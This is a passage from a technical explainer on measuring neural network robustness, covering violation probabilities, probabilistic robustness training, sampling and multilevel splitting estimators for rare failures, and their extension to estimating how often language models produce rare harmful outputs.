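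The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input, and a counterexample whose output misses the violation condition by up to 0.0001 earns points but does not refute another tool's proof. A tool that finds a true counterexample keeps its points even if the output is slightly below 0 when the organisers run it, and a tool that correctly proves a ball robust also keeps its points.

The organisers' computation also rounds, so it can still make an error. If the true score is −0.000001 but the recomputed one is 0.000001, the organisers will treat a correct proof as wrong. Using the same software ensures that everyone who repeats the test gets the same verdict, but that verdict may not be mathematically true.

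This sensitivity comes from asking a yes-or-no question. When the highest score in a ball rises from −0.000001 to 0.000001, the verdict changes from "proved robust" to "counterexample found", although the worst-case margin changes by only 0.000002. The violation probability usually rises only from 0 to a tiny positive number.

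## Asking how likely a failure is

The violation probability is less sensitive than a verdict to tiny changes in the score, because it weighs counterexamples by how likely they are to occur. Webb and colleagues define it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by way of an input model, the probability distribution from which the perturbed inputs come. If $q(x)$ is the density of that distribution, then

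$$p = P_{x \sim q}\big(s(x) \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge 0]\; q(x)\, dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge 0]$ is 1 at a counterexample and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the counterexamples. If every input in the ball is equally likely, $p$ is the fraction of the ball's volume that counterexamples fill.

Probabilistic robustness is the requirement that $p$ is no higher than a chosen tolerance ρ. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, made this requirement a goal of training. Under their definition, a network fails on an image only if it misclassifies more than a share ρ of the image's random perturbations. (Some papers use "probabilistic robustness" for the number $1 - p$ itself.)

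### A probability of zero is not a proof

If a ball contains no counterexamples, $p$ is 0 for every input model that stays inside the ball. But $p$ can also be 0 when the ball does contain counterexamples. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, the counterexamples are isolated points, so $p$ is 0 under uniform noise even where the correct verdict is "counterexample found".

Even with ρ = 0, Robey and colleagues' requirement allows failures on any set of perturbations with probability 0, so it is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* at first equates $p = 0$ with a formally verified network, but acknowledges in its discussion that counterexamples may still exist in a set of probability 0.

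For a continuous network, this gap is mostly a technicality if the input model gives every part of the ball some probability, because it then arises only when $s$ reaches 0 without rising above it. The gap matters more when the input model leaves out part of the ball. For example, if the model only darkens pixels and every counterexample requires brightening one, $p$ is 0 however many counterexamples there are.

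Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can move an input outside the ball. The failure probability $p$ can therefore be positive even when a verifier has proved the whole ball robust.

### Why a small failure rate can be acceptable

The case for a tolerance above 0 is that most practical applications already accept some risk. According to Zhao, engineers express the risk for a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, as the number of failures per unit of time. For a system that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they use the probability of failure per demand. Safety standards set the acceptable level according to how critical the system is.

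To compare $p$ with such a level, a developer has to convert it. Suppose a car's camera network has $p = 10^{-6}$ and classifies ten images per second. In 1,000 hours of driving it classifies 36 million images, so the expected number of failures is

$$36{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 36$$

This assumes that $p$ averages $10^{-6}$ over the images the car processes, that the real noise follows the input model, and that the network would classify every image correctly if there were no noise.

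The expected number of failures does not depend on whether they are independent, but the chance of a trouble-free hour does. With independent failures, that chance is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{36{,}000}$, or about 96.5%. If a smear on the lens makes each failure last for ten images in a row, the 36 failures expected in 1,000 hours are grouped into about 3.6 incidents, and the chance of a trouble-free hour rises to 99.6%.

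Dependence between failures can also make a system less safe. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. Suppose the car acts on a classification only if three consecutive images share it. If failures are independent, the chance that three given images all fail is $10^{-18}$. With the smear, the images tend to fail together, so the rule offers hardly any protection.

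At ten images per second, one expected failure in 10,000 hours requires a $p$ of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The strictest tolerance in Robey and colleagues' main experiments was 1%, which allows one expected failure every ten seconds at the same rate. Tests at that level can help a developer choose between two networks, but the tolerance is far too loose to show that either is safe enough for a car.

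### The number depends on the noise

The violation probability $p$ depends on the input model as well as the network. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 networks under three kinds of noise. At a noise level of 0.1, the network with ordinary training failed on 38% of perturbations under uniform noise, 56% under Gaussian noise, and 57% under Laplace noise, which produces very large values more often than Gaussian noise does.

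Whether the pixels change together can matter far more. Consider again the classifier that adds up 784 pixels, and the image with a margin of 70. If each pixel changes by an independent random amount of up to 0.1, $p$ is below $10^{-135}$. Now suppose the lighting changes, so that every pixel shifts by the same random amount $u$, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The score shifts by $784u$, which is uniform between −78.4 and 78.4, and so

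$$p = \frac{78.4 - 70}{156.8} \approx 5.4\%$$

Any single pixel behaves identically in the two cases, so a developer who measured the noise one pixel at a time could not tell the cases apart.

The usual reply is that the developer should choose the input model from evidence about the application. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that such evidence is often unavailable. They propose choosing a set $Q$ of plausible distributions and reporting the worst result over the set:

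$$p_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{q \in Q} P_{x \sim q}\big(s(x) \ge 0\big)$$

To estimate this, they train a noise generator to make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. The generator draws low-resolution noise from a mixture of Gaussians, enlarges it to the size of the image, and constrains it to the perturbation ball. They then apply the generator to test images and count the classifier's failures.

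With changes of up to 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network had a failure rate of 2.8% under uniform noise, 4.7% under Gaussian noise and 23.7% under the learned noise. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, a network of the same design had a failure rate of 4.8% under uniform noise and 46.8% under the learned noise. The learned noise may cause more failures partly because it is made by enlarging a small pattern, so neighbouring pixels change together, as in the lighting example.

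Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but their results show that the search can miss the worst distribution. Letting the noise depend on the image cannot lower the true worst-case rate, because the generator could ignore the image. Yet doing so lowered the estimate for the CIFAR-10 network from 26.8% to 15.8%. The 23.7% figure comes from noise that could depend on both the image and its correct class. Noise that depended only on the class reached 35.1%, so the true worst-case rate for noise that can depend on both must be at least that high.

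Choosing $Q$ replaces choosing a single distribution, and it can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues prove that if $Q$ includes every distribution on the ball, even those that always produce the same perturbation, the measure becomes the yes-or-no verdict again. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* acknowledges that an attacker does not sample at random, and a distribution that always picks the one harmful perturbation describes such an attacker. The measure is therefore useful only if someone can justify excluding some distributions.

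### How bad the failures are

The violation probability $p$ counts every failure equally. Suppose two networks, C and D, each advise an aircraft in 100 equally likely situations, and $s$ is the number of metres by which the aircraft breaches a minimum safe distance. In 99 situations, the aircraft has 10 metres to spare with either network, so $s = -10$. In the last, it breaches the limit by 1 metre with network C and by 200 metres with network D, but $p = 1\%$ for both.

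Robey and colleagues borrow two measures from finance that look at the bad end of the distribution. Value-at-risk is the lowest level that $s$ exceeds with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 5% it is −10 for both networks, because it disregards the single bad case. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of $s$ over the worst share ρ of cases, here the worst five:

$$\text{C: } \frac{1 + 4 \times (-10)}{5} = -7.8 \qquad\qquad \text{D: } \frac{200 + 4 \times (-10)}{5} = 32$$

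With ρ = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As ρ shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst case, apart from cases with probability 0.

CVaR is also easier to use in training, because it equals the smallest value of a simple expression:

$$\text{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, E\big[\max(s - \alpha,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

For each image, Robey and colleagues draw random perturbations and adjust α by gradient steps. They then update the network using only the perturbations whose loss (the training penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) is above α.

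For an image classifier, CVaR depends on the scale of the class scores, as the worst-case margin does. It also does not reflect whether a misclassification is harmless or dangerous unless the developer includes the severity of each error in $s$.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* suggests another way to reflect severity, by giving harmful situations more weight in the input model. But then $p$ is no longer the frequency of failures in use, so the conversion to expected failures no longer works.

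### From one image to many

So far, $p$ has described the perturbations of a single image. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a measure for a whole source of images, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability that the network gives the right label when someone draws a random image and then a random perturbation of it. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which this equals the average of the separate probabilities for each image. If the network fails on 0.1% of perturbations for 60% of images, and on 2% for the other 40%, the overall failure rate is

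$$0.6 \times 0.1\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 0.86\%$$

and the tower robustness is 99.14%. Zhao's guide lists nearly the same quantity under the name "total statistical robustness", from work published in 2021.

Mu and Lim's main addition is a pair of limits on this average, which they calculate from the share $A$ of images that meet a tolerance ρ. An image that meets the tolerance has a failure rate between 0 and ρ, and one that does not has a rate between ρ and 1. The overall failure rate therefore lies between

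$$\rho\,(1 - A) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho A + (1 - A)$$

If 95% of images meet a tolerance of 1%, the overall failure rate is between 0.05% and 5.95%. Mu and Lim widen these limits because a test on a finite sample of perturbations can put an image in the wrong group. Of the six CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, the one trained with CVaR had the highest guaranteed tower robustness, at just over 90.6%. A network trained against attacks came second, with slightly more than 80%.

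They prefer the average partly because it removes the tolerance, which needs its own justification and which a developer could raise to get a better score. But the average doesn't show whether failures cluster on certain images. Suppose one network fails on 1% of perturbations for every image, while another always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have a tower robustness of 99%. At a tolerance of 0.5%, no images pass for the first network and 99% pass for the second. To detect this difference, a developer needs the value of $p$ for each image, or at least the pass rates at several tolerances.

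The "global" guarantee covers only future images from the same source as the test images. If the test photographs all show dry roads, the average does not apply to snowy ones. Zhao points to the operational profile, a software engineering term for the mix of inputs a system receives in use.

### Does training against attacks make random failures rarer?

Adversarial training, which uses the perturbed images that an attack finds, usually lowers a network's accuracy on unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues argued that accepting a few failures could avoid most of that loss.

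They proved this for a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of data in $d$ dimensions. Resisting every perturbation lowers accuracy by an amount that does not vanish as $d$ grows, but resisting all but a fixed share ρ of them lowers it by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, however small ρ is. This is because the effects of a random perturbation mostly cancel, as they do for the 784-pixel classifier, so it rarely moves an input far in the one direction that affects the classifier's output.

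In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an image passed if the network correctly classified at least 99 of 100 random perturbations of up to 8/255. Their CVaR-trained network passed on 88.55% of the test images, compared with 82.90% for the best adversarially trained network and about 79% for ordinary training. Its accuracy without noise was 93.82%, almost the same as with ordinary training, but a gradient attack reduced it to 0.71%. Mu and Lim criticise the use of only 100 samples. With that sample size, an image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

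*PRBench* found the opposite ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 13 methods, using seven datasets and ten network designs. The table gives their results for one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The failure rates cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns show the success rate multiplied by the accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise.

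| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Failures, noise up to 0.03 | Failures, noise up to 0.1 | Right before and after, 0.03 | Right before and after, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 2.36% | 38.35% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 0.88% | 17.68% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 1.33% | 21.38% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Gradient attack | 83.83% | 46.34% | 0.37% | 3.41% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
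| Widest failure region | 86.35% | 44.01% | 0.32% | 2.99% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The method in the last row is a hybrid that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the counterexample with the largest region of other counterexamples around it, even if another has a higher loss. It took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for the gradient attack and 3 for uniform noise.

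Training against the gradient attack reduced random failures at a noise level of 0.1 by a factor of about eleven compared with ordinary training. Under Gaussian noise at that level, the attack-trained network failed on 5.5% of perturbations, compared with 16.6% for a network trained on Gaussian noise itself.

The likely reason can be seen in the 784-pixel classifier, which needs a margin of more than 23.5 to resist every change of up to 0.03 per pixel. Independent random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel shift its score by only about 1.6, so a margin that large makes random failures practically impossible, even though the noise limit is more than three times the attack limit.

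The two papers rank the methods differently mainly because they treat misclassified images differently. Zhang and colleagues found that Robey and colleagues' code included images that the network gets wrong even without noise. Such images nearly always count as failures under Robey and colleagues' published definition, which lowers the scores of adversarially trained networks because they are less accurate. Dividing Robey and colleagues' pass rates by accuracy gives about 94% for the CVaR-trained network and 98% for one trained against a gradient attack, the same ranking as in *PRBench*.

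Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they measure different things. *PRBench* measures how often noise spoils a right answer. For a user who wants as many right answers as possible, the last two columns of the table are more relevant, and there noise training comes first for small noise and the hybrid for large noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random failures. That holds for the failure rates in the table, but for small noise, choosing the gradient attack over noise training would lower the share of right answers by nearly ten percentage points.

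*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) confirms that training against attacks makes random failures rarer, and tries to go further. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured these results:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under gradient attack | Failures at noise scale 0.1 | Failures at noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0% | 50.2% | 83.6% |
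| One-step attack | 87.16% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
| Gradient attack | 82.00% | 45.80% | 4.7% | 23.0% |
| Their method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 4.5% | 19.4% |

Their method reduced random failures slightly more than training on the gradient attack did, but its accuracy under attack was 13 points lower. The network trained on a one-step attack had almost no resistance to stronger attacks, yet it failed under random noise far less often than the ordinary network.

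The method's main theorem limits $p$ to the average loss under random noise divided by the smallest loss that any counterexample can have. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this minimum is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because a counterexample leaves the right class with at most half of the predicted probability. An average loss of 0.0069 would thus guarantee that $p$ is at most 1%.

Minimising the average loss under random noise means training on random noise. The tested method instead trains on perturbations from a noisy gradient search and weights each in proportion to $e^{-\beta \times \text{loss}}$, so those with a higher loss count slightly less. With β = 0.001, the paper's example value, a loss of 10 reduces the weight by only 1%, so the method is close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack. The evidence for it comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

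## Estimating very small failure probabilities by sampling

The failure rates in those training experiments ranged from about 0.3% to 84%, which random sampling can measure easily. The car in the earlier example needed a failure rate of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ to limit expected failures to one in 10,000 hours, and measuring a rate that small takes far more samples.

The plain method draws $n$ perturbed inputs from the input model, runs the network on each, and reports the share that are counterexamples. The standard deviation of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$, the violation probability, gives the relative error:

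$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

On average, $n$ samples contain $np$ counterexamples. Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 counterexamples, and therefore about $100/p$ samples.

| Violation probability | Samples for 10% relative error | Time at 100,000 network runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^5$ | 1 second |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^8$ | 17 minutes |
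| $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | 4 days |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{14}$ | 32 years |

Finding one counterexample with 95% probability takes only about $3/p$ samples, so estimating the probability of a rare failure takes roughly 33 times as many samples as finding one. Rare failures are a bigger problem for plain sampling than for the yes-or-no check it was meant to replace, because a verifier or an attack can sometimes find a very rare counterexample immediately. But where failures are common enough, plain sampling works on networks far too large for any verifier.

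### Testing a threshold instead

A developer who has to keep $p$ below 1% may not care whether it is 0.02% or 0.03%. For such cases, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether $p$ is below a threshold θ without estimating $p$ itself. The user also chooses a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PROVERO answers "yes" if $p$ is at most θ and "no" if $p$ is above θ + η. If $p$ is between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed.

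With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, estimating $p$ precisely enough to decide takes more than 55 million samples by a standard formula, whatever the value of $p$. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples if $p$ is 30%. On a network that takes 71 milliseconds per input, PROVERO would finish in five minutes, while the estimate would take more than 1,000 hours.

The saving comes from trying easy comparisons first. To tell $p \le \theta_1$ from $p > \theta_2$ with error probability δ, PROVERO draws

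$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2 - \theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples. Telling 15% from 25% takes about 870, and if $p$ turns out to be above 25%, it is certainly above the 10% threshold. Telling 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold and halves them step by step, so it reaches the expensive comparison only when $p$ is close to θ. It divides the permitted error among all the comparisons it might make.

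On 33 MNIST networks, with θ = 0.01%, PROVERO used an average of 80,424 samples per check, 687 times fewer than the estimation formula requires. The margin in those checks was 0.1%, ten times the threshold, so a "yes" was reliable evidence only that $p$ was at most 0.11%. PROVERO also finished each check within 2,000 seconds on five ImageNet classifiers. The verifier ERAN ran out of time on all five, though the two tools check different properties.

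*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the series of comparisons with a single test. The test was designed to check whether a compiler, the software that converts a trained network into faster code, has changed the network's predictions, but it also works for ordinary robustness checks. After each sample, it computes lower and upper confidence limits for $p$. It stops with "yes" once the upper limit is at or below θ, and with "no" once the lower limit is above θ + η. If neither happens before a fixed maximum number of samples, it returns "none".

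Checking the confidence limits after every sample raises the chance of error. A 99% confidence interval misses the true value 1% of the time at any one check, but the chance of at least one miss over thousands of checks is much greater, and a test that stops as soon as the interval supports an answer tends to stop on a miss. Li and colleagues avoid this either by dividing the error probability among the planned checks or by using wider limits that hold at all checks together. The chance of a wrong "yes" and the chance of a wrong "no" are then each at most δ. Their rules are stricter than PROVERO's because either answer counts as wrong when $p$ lies between θ and θ + η.

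Both tools searched for the largest radius at which $p$ stays below 1%, with 50 images in each of four settings. The new test needed an average of 83,000 to 143,000 samples per search, depending on the setting and the type of confidence limit, and PROVERO needed 349,000 to 509,000. Part of that gap arises because the new test is allowed to return "none". PROVERO still needed about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many samples as versions of the new test that had to answer under PROVERO's looser rules.

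In these radius searches, the 1% error probability applies to each radius tested. A search tests up to 32 radii, so the guarantee for a whole search is only 68% to 78%. Restoring it to 99% took about one and a half times as many samples. The verdict that defines the critical radius changes only once as the ball grows, but the violation probability can rise and then fall. For example, if the counterexamples on a line are the points between 1 and 2 units from the centre, they fill half of a ball of radius 2 but only 5% of a ball of radius 20.

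A radius found by random sampling also does not reliably indicate what an attacker can do. PROVERO's radii, for a threshold of 0.1%, had an average correlation of 0.86 with the distances at which a gradient attack succeeded. Li and colleagues, using a different attack and threshold, found an average correlation of about 0.55 across 24 combinations of network and dataset. For two large ImageNet classifiers, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.20.

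Threshold tests save the most samples when $p$ is far above θ. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a documented compiler bug changed the network's answer on 6.5% of perturbed inputs, and a test with a threshold of 0.1% rejected the faulty version after a median of about 1,000 samples. Accepting a network can take many more. In their easiest checks on compiled networks, lowering θ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ raised the average number of samples from about 12,400 to 129,000. In the hardest setting, the average rose from 38,000 to two million, and only one of 50 inputs passed.

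This growth is unavoidable for any test that draws independent samples and uses only whether each one fails. Ruling out a violation probability above θ takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/\theta$ samples, by the formula given earlier, even if none of them fails. For θ = $10^{-12}$ and δ = 1%, that is 4.6 trillion samples, which would take almost a year and a half at 100,000 runs per second.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting, step by step

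A sample that isn't a counterexample still carries information, because its score $s$ shows how close it came. Webb and colleagues use these scores in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, descends from a technique that physicists published in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. It replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. If 10% of perturbations reach a certain score, and 10% of those reach a higher one, then 1% of all perturbations reach the higher score. With levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

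$$p = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

The classifier that adds up 784 pixels makes a good example, because its answer is known. An image with a margin of about 11.3 has a violation probability of roughly $10^{-12}$ when each pixel changes by an independent random amount of up to 0.1. If each level keeps one sample in ten, the levels fall approximately here:

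| Level | Score required | Share of all perturbations that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.2 | $10^{-1}$ |
| 2 | −7.5 | $10^{-2}$ |
| 6 | −3.6 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 11 | −0.5 | $10^{-11}$ |
| 12 | 0 | $10^{-12}$ |

The algorithm finds these levels as it runs, so users don't need to know them in advance. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, it works as follows.

1. **Sample.** Draw 10,000 perturbed images from the input model and compute $s$ for each.
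2. **Set a level.** Sort the scores and find the value that the top 10% reach, which is about −9.2 in the first round. If this value is above 0, use 0 instead.
3. **Multiply.** Work out the fraction of images at or above the level, and multiply the running estimate by it. The running estimate starts at 1.
4. **Keep the survivors and resample.** Discard every image below the level. Then draw 10,000 images with replacement from the 1,000 that remain, so that each survivor has about ten copies.
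5. **Move the copies.** Propose a small random change to a copy. If the changed image is outside the ball or its score is below the level, leave the copy where it was. Otherwise accept the change. Do this 1,000 times for every copy.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

Step 5 is the Metropolis–Hastings method for the case where all perturbations in the ball are equally likely. For other input models, the algorithm also rejects some of the moves towards less likely images, in proportion to how much less likely those images are. The moves turn the copies into new images spread over the whole region above the level. Without them, the second round would contain only 1,000 different images, the third about 100, and the algorithm would soon be unable to reach higher scores. Webb and colleagues adjust the size of the moves during the run so that the algorithm accepts roughly 23%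 of them.

Each level takes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million network runs, so 12 levels take about $1.2 \times 10^8$ runs, or 20 minutes at 100,000 runs per second.

Splitting can be as accurate as $10^{14}$ plain samples. Suppose the moves work perfectly, so each round starts with 10,000 independent images from above the current level. The relative variance of each estimated fraction is then $0.9/(0.1 \times 10{,}000) = 0.0009$. Over 12 levels this adds up to 0.0108, which gives a relative error of about 10%. In this case, splitting needs about 800,000 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The number of runs also grows with the number of levels instead of with $1/p$, so a violation probability of $10^{-24}$ would take twice as many runs as $10^{-12}$, although the relative error would be somewhat larger.

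If the ball contains no counterexamples, the algorithm as described never ends, because the levels rise towards the highest score in the ball without reaching 0. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor, $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so once it is below the floor, the final estimate would be too. The algorithm then stops and returns 0. In one experiment they set the floor at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, which takes 109 levels to reach.

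### How splitting performed on trained networks

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on the 500 properties of the small car-collision network, where the correct answers were already known from verification. With the settings in the example above, splitting found a counterexample for all 172 properties that have one, including the eight that $10^{10}$ plain samples had missed, and returned 0 for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. The two methods gave matching estimates on the properties with common violations.

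Keeping a quarter or half of the samples at each level biased the estimates for the rarer violations, and the number of moves then strongly affected the results. When only a tenth were kept, 100 moves gave nearly the same results as 1,000.

The image experiments estimated $p$ around ten test images, at a range of radii, for networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A plain estimate from five billion samples took about 20 minutes, and splitting took a few minutes. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves. The number of plain samples needed does not depend on the input dimension, but the number of moves can, because a random step is less likely to go in a useful direction when there are more directions.

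The largest network tested had about two million parameters and was built for CIFAR-100. Memory limited the run to 300 samples at a time. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain samples. With so few samples, even perfect moves would leave a relative error of about 60% at $p = 10^{-12}$. Such an estimate could distinguish $10^{-12}$ from $10^{-9}$, but not two networks whose failure rates differ by 20%.

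On all the image networks, plain sampling could confirm the estimates only where violations were fairly common. For rarer violations, the evidence for the estimates is that repeated runs agreed closely and the estimates stabilized as the number of moves increased.

Splitting also produced the estimates for the MNIST training run described earlier, in which robustness at ε = 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds. The training technique, which raised its target radius from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 rounds, can also certify individual images. On this small network, certification ran out of memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 in every round, and at ε = 0.1 in every round before the 32nd, while splitting still produced estimates.

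At ε = 0.1, where both methods worked, they give a lower and an upper limit on the share of images that are robust, much as a verifier and an attack do. If the estimates are accurate, the upper limit is the share of images for which splitting returns 0, because some of those images may have counterexamples too rare for the run to find.

### What a zero estimate leaves open

When splitting returns a positive number, it has found counterexamples, and running the network on any of them confirms that the ball is not robust. A result of 0 is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the true probability may be positive but below the floor, or the counterexamples may form a set of probability zero, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark.

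The run may also have missed a region of counterexamples that is not especially rare. Suppose that in most of a ball $s$ rises gently to a peak of −0.5. A region of counterexamples far from that peak fills one millionth of the ball and is surrounded by images with very low scores. The first 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including a counterexample. If they include none, the survivors all lie on the slopes of the peak. Small moves can't take them to the counterexamples, because every route passes through images below the current level, which the algorithm rejects. The levels rise towards −0.5, and the run ends at the floor with an estimate of 0.

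Plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample in this ball after three million draws, which would take 30 seconds, but splitting would return the same wrong answer in about 99 runs out of 100. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, because all the runs may be missing the same region.

The error guarantees of PROVERO and of Li and colleagues' test hold for every network, because they require only independent samples from a fixed input model. For splitting, Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is correct on average if the samples at each level are perfect draws from the region above it. No practical number of moves ensures perfect draws for an arbitrary network. A user who needs a stated level of confidence can therefore use only fairly large thresholds. Estimating probabilities as small as $10^{-12}$ requires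 an assumption about the moves that is hard to check.

### Replacing one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) combines splitting with a threshold test that counts a network as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. The paper gives guarantees for this procedure that hold for a finite number of samples. The procedure is a "last particle" method, in which each step removes only the sample with the lowest score and replaces it with a copy of another sample. Random moves then shift the copy to a new position where its score is higher than that of the removed sample.

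In such a chain with $N$ samples, each step multiplies the estimate by $1 - 1/N$. If the moves are perfect and the scores vary continuously, the number of steps until every sample is a counterexample follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N \ln(1/p)$. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10^{-12}$, the mean is 27,631 steps and the standard deviation is 166.

This distribution gives a test of whether $p$ is below the critical level. Suppose that level is $10^{-12}$ and some samples are still not counterexamples after about 28,000 steps. If $p$ were $10^{-12}$ or more, the process would last that long only about 1% of the time, so the user can conclude that $p$ is smaller. With 1,000 moves per step, the test runs the network about 28 million times, whereas a test based on plain sampling needs 4.6 trillion runs. But the 1% again depends on the moves being good enough. In the ball with an isolated region,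 the chain would run past 28,000 steps nearly every time, and the user would wrongly conclude that $p$ is below $10^{-12}$.

### Using gradients to move the samples

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) measured how often the moves fall short in practice. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, they compared Webb and colleagues' method with one whose moves use the network's gradients, as an attack does.

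Gradients do not work well with sharp levels, so the newer method replaces the levels with a gradual weighting. Each perturbed input gets a weight of

$$e^{-\beta \max(-s,\,0)}$$

At β = 0 all inputs have the same weight. As β grows, inputs far from being counterexamples lose weight, and in the limit only counterexamples have any. The algorithm raises β in steps, discards and copies samples according to their weights, and multiplies the average weights from each step to estimate $p$. Between steps, it moves each sample partly along the gradient and partly at random, then uses an acceptance rule to correct the bias that the gradient introduces. An attack doesn't need this correction because it only has to find a counterexample, not estimate how common counterexamples are.

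On a linear classifier with a known failure probability of $10^{-6}$, gradients made only a small difference, which vanished as the number of network runs increased. At $10^{-12}$ they were clearly better. The contrast was sharper on an MNIST network with uniform noise of up to 0.15, where the gradient method settled on its final estimate with 10 moves per step. The older method needed at least 500. With fewer, its estimates were too low, so a developer who stopped early would have believed the network safer than it was. (Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two runs of the network, so a gradient move costs more than a random one, but not nearly enough to cancel this difference.)

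They also tested one image on each of two ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet18, with noise of up to 0.01, the older splitting method returned 0 even with many samples and many moves, while the gradient methods produced positive estimates. Splitting can therefore wrongly return 0 on an ordinary trained network as well as on a constructed example.

The true failure probability of the MNIST network was unknown. The reference value came from a long run of the gradient method itself, though the other methods converged to it when they had enough moves. Gradients also help only where they lead towards counterexamples. The SoundnessBench networks were trained to prevent this, so they would be a hard test for these estimators.

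### Rare failures of language models

Rare failures have become a practical concern for language models because so many people use them. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a developer who tested 100,000 messages would probably not see it.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. Several papers published in 2026 estimate how often a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer, so only the generated text is random.

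Unlike a perturbation ball, this setting involves no radius and no small change to an input. It also avoids the awkward choice of an input model, because the language model's own token probabilities define the distribution exactly. However, the estimate applies to a single prompt and does not measure how often users will write prompts like it.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They generate text from a biased distribution in which hard-to-read stories are more common, then correct for the bias. A story that is 1,000 times as likely under the biased distribution as under the model counts as one thousandth of a story in the estimate. To sample from the biased distribution, they cut a story at a random point, use the model to write a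 new ending, and accept or reject the result by a Metropolis–Hastings rule.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to splitting. The method generates many texts in parallel, which start with equal weights. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies some texts in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, a text with a weight of 1/1,000 might become ten copies with a weight of 1/10,000 each. The copies need no extra moves to diverge, because the model continues each one with different random tokens. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that count as failures, and it is correct on average however the texts are grouped.

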